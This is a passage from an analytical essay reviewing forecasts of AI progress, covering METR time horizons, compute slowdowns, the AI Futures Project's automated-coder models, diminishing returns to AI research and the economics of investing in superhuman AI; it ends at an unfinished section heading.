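Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what such a slowdown would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that algorithms improve according to the standard research equation, with experimental compute as the only research input. Efficiency then settles into growing r times as fast as experimental compute. If compute for experiments and compute for training grow in step:

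*growth rate of time horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth rate of compute*

Here e is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1 per cent. From 2019 to 2025, horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, which in this model is possible only if e was constant. Horizon growth is therefore proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth would halve horizon growth.

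The time horizon doubled about every seven months in that period. If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold a year to 2.1-fold, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon would double every 14 months. At 1.3-fold, a doubling would take 40 months. Algorithmic progress would also slow, because it depends on experiments that use compute. At that rate of compute growth, a threefold yearly gain from algorithms would shrink to about 1.2-fold, compared with 1.5-fold in the earlier example, and underestimating the difficulty tenfold would add five years instead of 3.4.

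Whitfill and colleagues checked whether e is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms, so differences between them come mostly from compute. A single value of e fitted the 30 data points well over about four orders of magnitude (an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for how compute was split between model size and data). They estimated e at about 0.45, so doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the effective compute. However, they inferred most of the horizons from scores on other tests, and the trend bends slightly downwards for the largest models. They don't consider the evidence decisive.

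The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by *The Information* in September 2025, and assumes that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at nearly its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would arrive in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend predicts. The delay would be seven years for one-month tasks at 80 per cent reliability, but only about two years for one-week tasks at 50 per cent, because most of the progress needed for those comes before the slowdown.

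When Whitfill and colleagues allowed returns to compute to diminish slightly, as the data suggested, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. They therefore treat their main results as a lower bound on the delay if returns do diminish.

The model leaves out both human and AI researchers, so a software intelligence explosion cannot occur in it. Adding human staff changes the results little. With OpenAI's workforce growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would cut horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The effect of adding AI researchers could be large, and Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until a software-only singularity begins. The estimated delays of two to seven years therefore assume that AI does little to speed up its own development.

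### METR's trend and where it runs out

The growth rate also matters more than the starting point for time horizons. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. A horizon of one month of working time is about eight doublings away. At one doubling every 218 days, models would reach it 4.8 years after o1's release, in autumn 2029. At one every 131 days, METR's later figure for models from 2023 onwards, they would reach it in autumn 2027. If o1's measured horizon were off by a factor of two, the date would move by only four to seven months.

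The paper predicted that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat, though extra investment in algorithms would make up part of the loss. It also predicted that AI research would probably be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed the trend up. But the longest task behind METR's estimates took people 18.5 hours. METR's tests therefore stop being informative at about the horizon where the paper predicted the trend would change, and any date for a one-week or one-month horizon is an extrapolation.

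Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons are far shorter in real work, which is messier than benchmark tasks. His evidence is data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. A constant gap would make little difference to forecasts. If real horizons were an eighth as long as METR's, they would reach any given level three doublings later, or about a year at the recent pace. More seriously, Naam finds that between June and October 2026 the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80 per cent of the time rose much more slowly than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but if the slower growth continued, forecasts based on the METR trend would be off by years.

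### The AI Futures Project's model

In the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later revised this to about 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before allowing for any help from AI, they expected it to take even longer, because growth in compute and staff would slow.

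The AI Futures Project's formal model first predicts when a company will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original version measured difficulty in time horizons. The group now calls this a huge weakness, because nobody knows how long a horizon is needed, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August 2026 it added two other measures: the revenue of the leading AI company, and "coding uplift", or how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

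In a simple version of the uplift method, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings. The table shows how the Automated Coder's arrival date changes when one of his estimates changes.

| Estimates | Months needed | Arrival |
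|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | Spring 2028 |
| Required uplift is 40 | 26 | Autumn 2028 |
| Present uplift is 4 | 13 | Autumn 2027 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Gain doubles every 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |

Doubling the required uplift adds five months, while halving the rate of growth adds 21, but the rate is poorly known. Kokotajlo based his five-month doubling time on two surveys of Anthropic staff, which gave an uplift of 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. The first figure is a median among 30 especially heavy users and the second is an average over a different group, so some of the increase may come from the change in who answered. He chose a longer doubling time than the surveys imply, partly because two colleagues sense that uplift is growing more slowly. The value of 1.04 comes from a METR study, and he treats it as roughly a lower bound.

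All three measures gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the inputs to each measure, and they acknowledge that they may have unintentionally favoured their existing views. The model also assumes that data grows in step with algorithms. Eli Lifland adds some time to account for this assumption and for undiscovered errors.

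AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved considerably within a year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasts changed little in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. This is a harder milestone, reached when a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

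A METR report estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the original scenario. If effective compute grew twice as fast on a logarithmic scale as the rate of 13.5-fold a year, underestimating the difficulty tenfold would delay superhuman AI by only five months.

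The 2027 forecast holds only if AI's contribution keeps rising, because the higher pace is not yet self-sustaining. The forecast also depends on a single uncertain estimate for one company. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion.

### Why forecasters disagree

The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the November update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks much of the update corrects a failure to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own progress.

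Forecasters outside this group had expected much less acceleration. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave 8 per cent. METR's central estimate is that progress at Anthropic is already twice as fast, although this estimate covers a single company and all of its progress.

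The latest dates for superhuman AI come from people who expect progress from current methods to level off. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, model the history of AI as a sum of S-curves. Each wave of technology grows exponentially at first, grows fastest at its midpoint and then levels off near a ceiling. They fitted the curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023 and checked the result against counts of AI papers. In their fit, the present wave grew fastest around 2024 and will fade between 2035 and 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough, so they think a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

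Counting systems and papers is a poor way to measure what AI can do, since one strong model may matter more than a hundred weak ones. An S-curve also has a ceiling by definition, and the height of that ceiling is hard to estimate from data that ends before the midpoint. Jin and colleagues' data ends one year before their estimated midpoint. Their paper does state its assumption that further progress will need a new kind of method, while the early forecasts assume that no obstacle ahead will need one.

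| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | AI's contribution to research keeps rising |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) | Trends in coding ability continue |
| Chan and colleagues | AI automates months-long AI research projects | Mid-2028 | Recent trends continue; they call this tentative |
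| *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* | One-month tasks, 50% success | Autumn 2029 | Horizons double every 218 days |
| Whitfill and colleagues | One-month tasks, 50% success | 2033 | Compute slows after 2028; AI labour adds nothing |
| Jin and colleagues | Singularity | Not foreseeable | Current methods level off |

Some of the spread in dates arises because the forecasts use different milestones. An Automated Coder need not have good research judgement, and the milestone for one-month tasks requires a model to complete only half of them. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as is technically possible, so a delay caused by a deliberate slowdown would not show that its forecast was wrong.

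The two forecasts for one-month tasks measure the same thing and differ by four years only because of slower compute growth. The gap between 2033 and 2027 has more to do with AI's role in research. Whitfill and colleagues set that role to zero, while Lifland and colleagues think it already accounts for most of a doubling in pace. If Lifland and colleagues are right about the present, the compute slowdown that begins around 2028 would come too late to prevent an early arrival. If Naam is right that ability in real work is growing slowly, AI will still be short of the milestone when budgets level off, and each remaining tenfold step will take years.

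## If returns diminish, what form would the transition take?

If r is below 1, better software alone cannot keep speeding up software research. Progress could still become much faster than it is today, depending on hardware, revenue and AI's abilities outside research. There are four main possibilities.

| Outcome | Condition | Course of progress |
|---|---|---|
| A burst that fades | AI does all AI research, r is below 1 and hardware is fixed | The pace jumps, then falls |
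| Steady growth at a higher rate | As above, but compute keeps growing exponentially | The pace rises to a new level and stays there |
| Acceleration carried by hardware and revenue | Software, hardware and income strengthen each other enough to outweigh diminishing returns | The pace keeps rising, with delays for building |
| Acceleration confined to easily checked fields | AI keeps getting better at AI research faster and faster, but less and less of the gain carries over to other work | Mathematics and code speed up, while most of the economy does not |

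One outcome can lead to another. A laboratory could make a burst of progress when AI takes over its research, settle into steady growth while its supply of chips expands, and begin to accelerate years later, once AI also designs better chips.

### A burst that fades

When AI takes over all AI research, the research workforce grows enormously in a short time, and the pace of progress jumps. With r below 1, each doubling of efficiency then takes longer than the last, so the pace starts to fall. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* cites an estimate of this early progress from a technical note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. With r set at 0.7, no growth in compute and median guesses for everything else, the estimate was 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation.

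This figure depends heavily on the size of the initial jump. Forethought attributes half of recent AI progress to software. If the note counts progress in the same way, 3.5 years of overall progress on fixed hardware would require seven years' worth of software progress at the recent rate. Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. If software accounts for half of that growth on a logarithmic scale, efficiency grows about 3.2-fold a year, or roughly 3,200-fold over seven years.

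The next table shows how fast software progress would have to be at the start, compared with today, to achieve that gain within a year. The last column gives the starting pace implied by Forethought's scenario, in which 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher. This is counted as 900 times as many researchers.

| Lambda (λ), with r at 0.7 | Starting pace needed | Starting pace with 900 times the researchers |
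|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 times today's | 900 times |
| 0.5 | 19 times | 30 times |
| 0.25 | 11 times | 5.5 times |

The 3.5 years are therefore plausible if lambda is around 0.5 or higher, but not if extra researchers mostly duplicate each other's work. Faster researchers duplicate less work than additional ones do, so the jump could be larger than the estimates in the table. A shortage of chips for experiments would make it smaller.

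The research equation may also be wrong for such a large workforce. Standard growth models assume that each doubling of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because adding researchers helps only as far as a project can be divided into useful tasks to do at the same time. The article still treats a technological explosion as probable once AI automates research.

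Automation is also likely to be gradual. By the time AI does all the research, earlier systems will have sped it up considerably and found many of the easier improvements. If research were already running at four times the human-only pace, a jump to 19 times the human-only pace would be a further speedup of a little under five times.

The burst would fade quickly. With lambda at 0.5 and a jump just large enough to produce the 3.5 years, progress would continue as follows.

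| Year after full automation | Progress during the year, in years at today's pace | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 6.5 |

By the third year, progress is slower than today. After about seven years, AI is no more advanced than it would have been at today's pace. But today's pace includes growth in compute, which the burst excludes.

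During the first year, a burst would be hard to tell from an explosion. Forethought's simulations give about a 60 per cent chance that three or more years of progress would fit into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance for ten or more. A fading burst can also fit three years of progress into one. A better sign is whether successive doublings of efficiency take less time, as in an explosion, or more, as in a burst. In this example, the first doubling takes just under two weeks and the twelfth takes about nine weeks.

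A burst can also fade when r is above 1, if AI can improve only part of the process. In one model from Cunningham and colleagues, training requires two computations, and AI makes only one of them more efficient. If both use the same amount of compute at first, cutting one's compute by a factor of 100 almost doubles overall efficiency. Cutting it by another factor of 100 adds only about 1 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as running models more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures.

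### Steady growth at a higher rate

The burst fades because the laboratory gets no new chips. If compute keeps growing exponentially, the automated workforce grows with it, and progress can settle at a constant rate higher than today's. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates how much higher. He built it after Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that automating AI research would speed up progress even without a software intelligence explosion.

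Part of the gain comes from faster growth in the number of researchers. Laboratories now add researchers by hiring, but after automation the number of AI researchers would grow as fast as the compute available to run them. More training compute would also make each AI researcher more capable.

The rest comes from feedback. Better software gives the laboratory more AI researchers but no more chips for experiments, so only the labour part of the returns to research feeds back. Suppose r, the returns to research, is 1.2 and labour accounts for half of research effort, so the labour part is 0.6. If outside growth in compute produces one doubling of efficiency, the extra AI labour from that doubling produces another 0.6 of a doubling, which produces a further 0.36, and so on. The total is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 doublings. If the labour part were 0.8, the total would be five, and at 1 it would have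 no limit.

With Davidson's quick best guesses for the inputs, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast as today. If software and compute each account for half of AI progress, overall progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast, and a decade of progress takes a little under five years.

This result assumes that compute keeps growing as fast as before, which seems unlikely to last long. After automation, all the growth in Davidson's calculator ultimately comes from growth in compute. If compute growth fell from 4.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year, overall progress would settle at a little over a third of today's pace, even with AI doing all the research. Compute would have to grow about twofold a year to match today's pace.

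### Acceleration carried by hardware and revenue

AI can also help design chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which advances in one make research in others more productive. Each sector has diminishing returns, but the links between sectors can more than offset this.

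A simple case has two sectors, software and hardware. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in either sector raises that sector's absolute rate of improvement by 0.6 per cent and the other's by 0.5 per cent. If software doubles while hardware stays the same, software improves about 1.5 times as fast in absolute terms. But it is now twice as good, so its percentage growth rate falls by 24 per cent. Progress in hardware alone would slow in the same way.

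If both sectors double, each improves 2.14 times as fast in absolute terms, so its percentage growth rate rises by 7 per cent. Both sectors therefore accelerate, although neither could do so alone. If the links between them were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the percentage growth rate would fall by 7 per cent each time both doubled.

Each sector's shortfall is how far its effect on itself is below 1. Two such sectors accelerate together if the product of the links between them is larger than the product of their shortfalls. Here 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 is larger than 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the two sectors accelerate together. A strong link in only one direction is not enough. If AI were excellent at designing chips but nobody could build them, the product of the links would be zero.

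Davidson and colleagues also include an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In their simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years.

The 5 per cent is surprising because it means that the other sectors need little automation. But full automation of software research is a premise of the simulation, so the six years are not a forecast from today. Chan and colleagues also note that hardware improvements usually take years of manufacturing and construction. If each stage of expansion takes between 18 months and three years, six years allow only two to four stages.

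The economic loop can work for a single company as well as for a whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues add its strength to that of the software loop, and acceleration sustains itself if the sum is above 1. Their loose calibration puts the software loop at about 0.6, because each index point raises research effort by about 9 per cent and the threshold for that loop alone is 15 per cent.

Suppose a company's revenue doubles each time its models gain 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it invests that revenue in compute, and half of its returns to research come from compute. The extra training compute then adds about 0.3 to the sum and the extra research compute adds about 0.15, which brings the total to 1.05, just above the threshold.

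The leading developer's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, so a single company may already meet the condition. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that such loops are operating within companies, and think they could accelerate AI even without a large effect on the economy. But a company cannot outgrow the economy for long, and AI has so far had little measurable effect on the economy's total output, which leaves the sum for the whole economy close to 0.6.

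### Acceleration confined to easily checked fields

AI progress could also accelerate in some skills and not others. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, useful for improving algorithms, from broad capabilities, useful for producing goods and services. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so AI could get better at that research at an ever faster rate while its usefulness to a hospital or a building firm grows slowly.

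Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much of each efficiency gain carries over to them, and whether that amount is falling. Suppose the research loop is strong enough to raise efficiency's growth rate by 7 per cent with each doubling. If the amount that carries over falls by 13 per cent with each doubling, the growth rate of broad capabilities still falls by about 7 per cent.

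The carry-over might fall because many fields outside AI research are short of data. Larger models may be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, a well-defined task of a kind that computers often do well already. Mathematics and most kinds of programming would probably accelerate along with AI research, because their results are also quick to check. Cunningham and colleagues say that the real division would be less sharp than in their model, and that gains in easily checked work may eventually spread.

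Fields also differ in how much they can gain from the same AI system. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three factors that matter in any field: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. In drug research, a model might propose a thousand good compounds in a day, but doctors would still have to wait years to learn whether patients lived longer.

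Chan and colleagues think AI could become superhuman in fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it becomes superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. But uneven progress has its own dangers. In their example, AI speeds up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine.

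Acceleration in narrow skills would also weaken the feedback loop by limiting revenue. Companies can sell better code and mathematics, but if AI stays mediocre at most other work, customers will have less reason to pay for the next tenfold increase in compute.

### Tasks that resist automation

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, explain why rapid automation need not cause explosive economic growth. They model the economy as a set of tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, that cannot easily replace one another. When machines take over a task, its product becomes cheap, and people spend a smaller share of their income on it. Farming, for example, became far more productive and shrank to a small share of spending in rich countries. The tasks that machines cannot do become a larger share of the economy and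 hold back its growth.

Steady automation can coexist with steady growth. In one version of the model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, and growth never accelerates. Growth explodes only under stronger conditions, such as the full automation of production or research.

The next table shows how much output could rise if AI did some tasks at no cost and in unlimited quantities, while everything else stayed the same. It sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5.

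| Share of spending on tasks that become free | Largest possible rise in output |
|---|---|
| 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 50% | Twofold |
| 90% | Tenfold |
| 100% | No limit |

Even an unlimited supply of free software would do little for total output if software were 2 per cent of spending and nothing else changed. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links". On this view, AI could eventually transform the economy, but the largest gains would come late, when few weak links were left.

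Cunningham and colleagues note that Jones's review largely sets aside the distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. Taking that distinction into account makes slow economic change look more likely. Weak links limit growth even when AI is improving at everything it does, and if the acceleration is narrow, AI may hardly improve at the tasks where the weak links are.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed several families of growth models and found that fully automating production would speed up growth dramatically, because machines could then build more machines. This result does not require automated research. Even without new inventions, robots in one factory could make the parts for a second, so the supply of labour would no longer depend on the number of people.

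The economist William Nordhaus (2015) looked for early signs of such a change in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* In his model, growth accelerates if computers and other information capital can readily replace labour as they get cheaper. Before growth explodes, productivity should grow faster, capital should receive a rising share of national income, and information capital should make up a rising share of all capital. Most of his tests were negative, and the few trends that fit the model's predictions were so slow that the threshold for explosive growth still seemed many decades away.

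His data predate the current AI boom, and the test based on information capital would probably look more favourable today. AI capital expenditure is approaching $1 trillion a year. The world invests about a quarter of its output, or more than $25 trillion a year, and AI accounts for up to 4 per cent of that. But this shows only that companies are buying computers, which they might do long before computers can replace much labour. Growth in productivity and in capital's share of income would be better evidence that computers are replacing labour.

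Nordhaus's tests are useful for detecting an acceleration that builds up through the wider economy. They would give little warning of one inside a few laboratories, because AI research could speed up greatly before it visibly affected national income.

### Difficult software and accumulated hardware

Difficulty usually delays a transition, but Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argue in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) that it can also make the transition more abrupt. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as the largest computers can barely run it, and the number of copies will grow only as computers improve. If software is the limit, hardware will keep getting cheaper and more plentiful while researchers look for the missing ideas. Once they find those ideas, they can run many copies of the AI at once, or run it much faster than a human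 thinks.

Suppose an undiscovered method would allow today's chips to run a million AI researchers. If someone finds it now, a million researchers start work. If someone finds it in five years and the stock of computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year, about 390 million start. If the stock has grown only 1.3-fold a year, the number is 3.7 million. The delay therefore makes the transition much more abrupt only if hardware grows fast.

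The argument therefore holds only if companies keep buying chips for other reasons while the search continues. If AI disappointed its customers for five years, investors would probably cut spending, and old chips would wear out or become too expensive to run. A long period of difficulty could then leave less usable hardware than a short one. The argument is strongest when existing AI is profitable enough to pay for more data centres but still lacks an ability it needs to do research by itself.

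The discovery must also be possible without ever larger experiments. If each advance in software depends on more compute, new ideas arrive along with new hardware, and less spare hardware builds up for a breakthrough to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that most past efficiency gains grew with the size of the training run, which suggests that software and hardware have tended to advance together. An algorithmic breakthrough that worked well even on small computers would fit Shulman and Sandberg's argument much better.

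Even with present methods, the transition could begin with a large jump without any further stockpile of computers, because training a leading model takes so much compute that the same computers can then run a very large number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company could already run the equivalent of millions of top researchers if expert-level AI cost no more to run than current systems.

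The stockpile affects how much progress speeds up at first, but it does not stop returns from diminishing. If r is below 1 and the supply of chips stops growing, 390 million AI researchers will produce a larger burst of progress than a million would, but progress will then slow as the remaining ideas become harder to find.

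## When does it pay investors to fund superhuman AI?

Companies will keep adding chips only while investors expect the chips to earn more than other uses of the money. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson used the supply of and demand for capital to work out when the whole economy could start growing very fast.

### Hanson's condition for very fast growth

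People supply capital by saving, and they want a return for it. In Hanson's model, the return they require is:

*r = p + a × g*

Here p is savers' impatience, about 3 per cent a year, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The constant a, about 1, accounts for a future dollar mattering less to someone who expects to be richer by then. With growth at 2 per cent, savers require a yearly return of 5 per cent.

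Technology determines which projects are available. Investors fund the best ones first, and the worst project they fund sets the market rate of return. Better projects could earn much more, but hardly anyone owns a long-term right to try an idea. Rivals therefore start as soon as they expect an ordinary return, and the race to be first uses up the extra return. Hanson concludes that a technology that makes a moderate number of projects far more productive may not change growth at all.

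He assumes, somewhat arbitrarily, that investors receive half of their projects' total benefit and the rest goes to other people, such as those who copy an invention. The first row of the table is his estimate for 1995, and the other rows follow from his equations.

| Share of capital used to make more capital | Total return on the worst funded project | Growth of consumption per person |
|---|---|---|
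| 34% | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 16% | 5% |
| 45% | 32% | 13% |
| 49% | 160% | 77% |

Growth becomes very fast only when even the least attractive project earns an enormous return, so a new technology has to improve almost every kind of investment. Bottlenecks make this difficult. In Hanson's example, free generation would save consumers little because most of the price of electricity covers its transport.

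Hanson also estimated when the accumulation of all new technologies might be enough to remove the model's limit on growth, which happens when savings reach 100 per cent of what investors could keep. That share rose from 34 per cent in 1825 to 68 per cent in 1995, and at that rate it would reach 100 per cent around 2150. In a published comment, Nick Bostrom pointed out that this trend rests on three data points once the very crude figure for 1750 is left out. People may also have saved more because saving had become safer. Hanson accepted that the extrapolation was especially problematic and said he had offered it mainly as an illustration.

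Bostrom thought superintelligence combined with nanotechnology would be broad enough to meet this condition. Hanson agreed that the two could have very wide applications, but doubted that early breakthroughs would lead quickly to more advanced ones. A narrower technology can still make its investors rich if rivals do not compete the profit away.

### The value of waiting

An investor who can choose when to invest holds an option, and economists value it much as they would a financial one. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and will turn out to be worth either $300 billion or nothing, with equal probability. Investing now brings an expected profit of $50 billion. If the investor can find out the result by waiting a year, she will invest only in the good case, which gives her a half chance of a $200 billion profit. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, that expected profit of $100 billion in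 a year is worth $91 billion today, so she should wait.

If the possible values were $200 billion and $100 billion, the average would be the same but waiting would be worth only $45 billion, so investing now would be better. Larger risks therefore normally favour waiting, as long as the investor can learn something in the meantime and cannot get her money back once she has spent it.

In *Breakthroughs, Backlashes and Artificial General Intelligence*, Gries and Naudé (2022) apply this reasoning to a firm trying to build a superintelligence. In standard option models, values drift up and down in small steps, but AI has a history of sudden changes. In 1973 a critical British report, the Lighthill Report, ended one period of investment. A boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from specialists, collapsed in the late 1980s, and hundreds of AI firms went bankrupt. Gries and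 Naudé therefore let the firm's prospects jump up after a breakthrough and down after a backlash.

The firm in their model spends a constant amount on research each year. At any moment it could launch what it has and earn a yearly profit Y. It should launch once that profit reaches:

*Y\* = [β / (β − 1)] × (r − m) × I*

I is everything the firm has spent on research, plus interest. Multiplying I by r − m, the interest rate less an adjustment for the jumps expected after launch, gives the yearly profit that would just repay this spending. The first factor raises the required profit to compensate for giving up the option to wait. If β is 2, the firm needs twice the break-even profit.

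In the next table the firm spends $10 billion a year, the interest rate is 5 per cent, β is 2 and m is zero.

| Years of research | Cost with interest | Yearly profit needed to launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $57 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 10 | $130 billion | $13 billion |
| 20 | $344 billion | $34 billion |
| 30 | $696 billion | $70 billion |

Suppose a breakthrough or a backlash comes every two years on average, and that a breakthrough raises the potential profit by $4 billion while a backlash lowers it by the same amount. If 60 per cent of these events are breakthroughs, the potential profit rises by an average of $0.4 billion a year. The profit needed to launch rises by at least $1 billion a year, so on average the potential profit falls further behind it, even though breakthroughs are more common than backlashes. If backlashes cancel out breakthroughs entirely, the model gives no finite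 expected launch date.

More frequent or larger surprises bring the launch forward only if breakthroughs outweigh backlashes by a large enough margin. Good prospects after launch can also make further research less attractive, so a firm may release an imperfect and possibly unsafe prototype.

Gries and Naudé conclude that pursuing a singularity would take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs, leaving it to governments and a few very large companies such as Google or Alibaba. Their equations show how this could happen, but they do not estimate any of the constants from data, so the conclusion depends on their judgement of how large those constants are likely to be. Their rule for when to launch also counts money the firm has already spent, which the firm should ignore if it cannot recover it. They also assume that the firm earns nothing before it launches, whereas AI companies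 sell models along the way.

### The break-even probability

A present-value calculation shows how cost, timing and market share affect the decision to invest. Suppose superhuman AI would be worth $10 trillion in profits when it arrives. A company expects to capture a fifth of this, but must first spend $100 billion a year for five years. If it discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, the spending is worth $379 billion today and its share of the profits $1,242 billion, so it breaks even if its chance of success is 31 per cent.

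| Case | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 31% |
| Success takes 10 years, with the same total bill | 40% |
| Success takes 10 years, at $100 billion a year | 80% |
| The yearly bill doubles | 61% |
| The company's share of the gains halves | 61% |
| 10 years, double the yearly bill and half the share | Not worth funding even if success is certain |

A delay alone moderately reduces investors' returns. It reduces them far more if the company has to keep paying researchers and buying chips in the meantime, as happens when the work is harder than expected. Losing half the market to imitators is as bad for investors as doubling the costs.

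Investors can lower the break-even probability by paying in stages. If the company could learn after two years whether the project was going to fail, and stop, that probability would fall from 31 to 17 per cent. Real tests are less clear, but a funding round lets investors look at revenue and new models before they commit more.

The calculation includes only future costs and gains. If five years pass without success and another five years at the same cost seem to offer a 31 per cent chance, continuing is as reasonable as starting was. A missed date therefore ends funding only if it lowers investors' estimate of the remaining chance of success or raises their estimate of the remaining cost.

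### Why companies invest early anyway

The option to wait is worth less if a rival could take the opportunity first. In the example of the $100 billion project, waiting was worth $91 billion and investing now was worth $50 billion. If the chance of losing the project to a rival during the year exceeds 45 per cent, investing now is better. In Hanson's races, the same pressure may lead companies to start so early that the average investor earns no more than an ordinary return.

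Income from products sold before superhuman AI arrives matters even more. If the company in the present-value example earned $60 billion a year from its current models, after the cost of running them, it would need only $40 billion a year from investors, and its break-even probability would fall to 12 per cent. If income from current models covered all the research costs, investors would not need to fund the research, and the probability of achieving superhuman AI would not matter to the decision.

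The third reason is the hope of a lasting advantage. At the recent pace, with effective compute growing 13.5-fold a year, a three-month lead means having 1.9 times as much effective compute as a rival. If AI research made progress ten times as fast, the same lead would mean having about 670 times as much. Investors who expect this will pay a great deal for a small lead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

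### Fast imitation

A lead is worth less if others catch up quickly. The clearest measure is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI put the lag at about a year in late 2024 and, using its Capabilities Index, at an average of about three months in October 2025. The two estimates use different methods, so the gap may have closed less than they suggest. A model that scores well on standard tests also may not be as good at paid work.

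Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a free equivalent appears. The developer makes an $8 billion profit with a one-year lead but loses $1 billion with a three-month lead. Copying is also cheaper than discovery, since an imitator can skip most of the failed experiments.

Sales figures suggest that customers will pay for a small lead in model quality. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier, although free models were available throughout. Reliability and convenient tools probably account for part of this. But a company has to keep renewing its lead. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes largely to a period when its models compared less well with those of OpenAI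 and others.

### Who is paying in 2026

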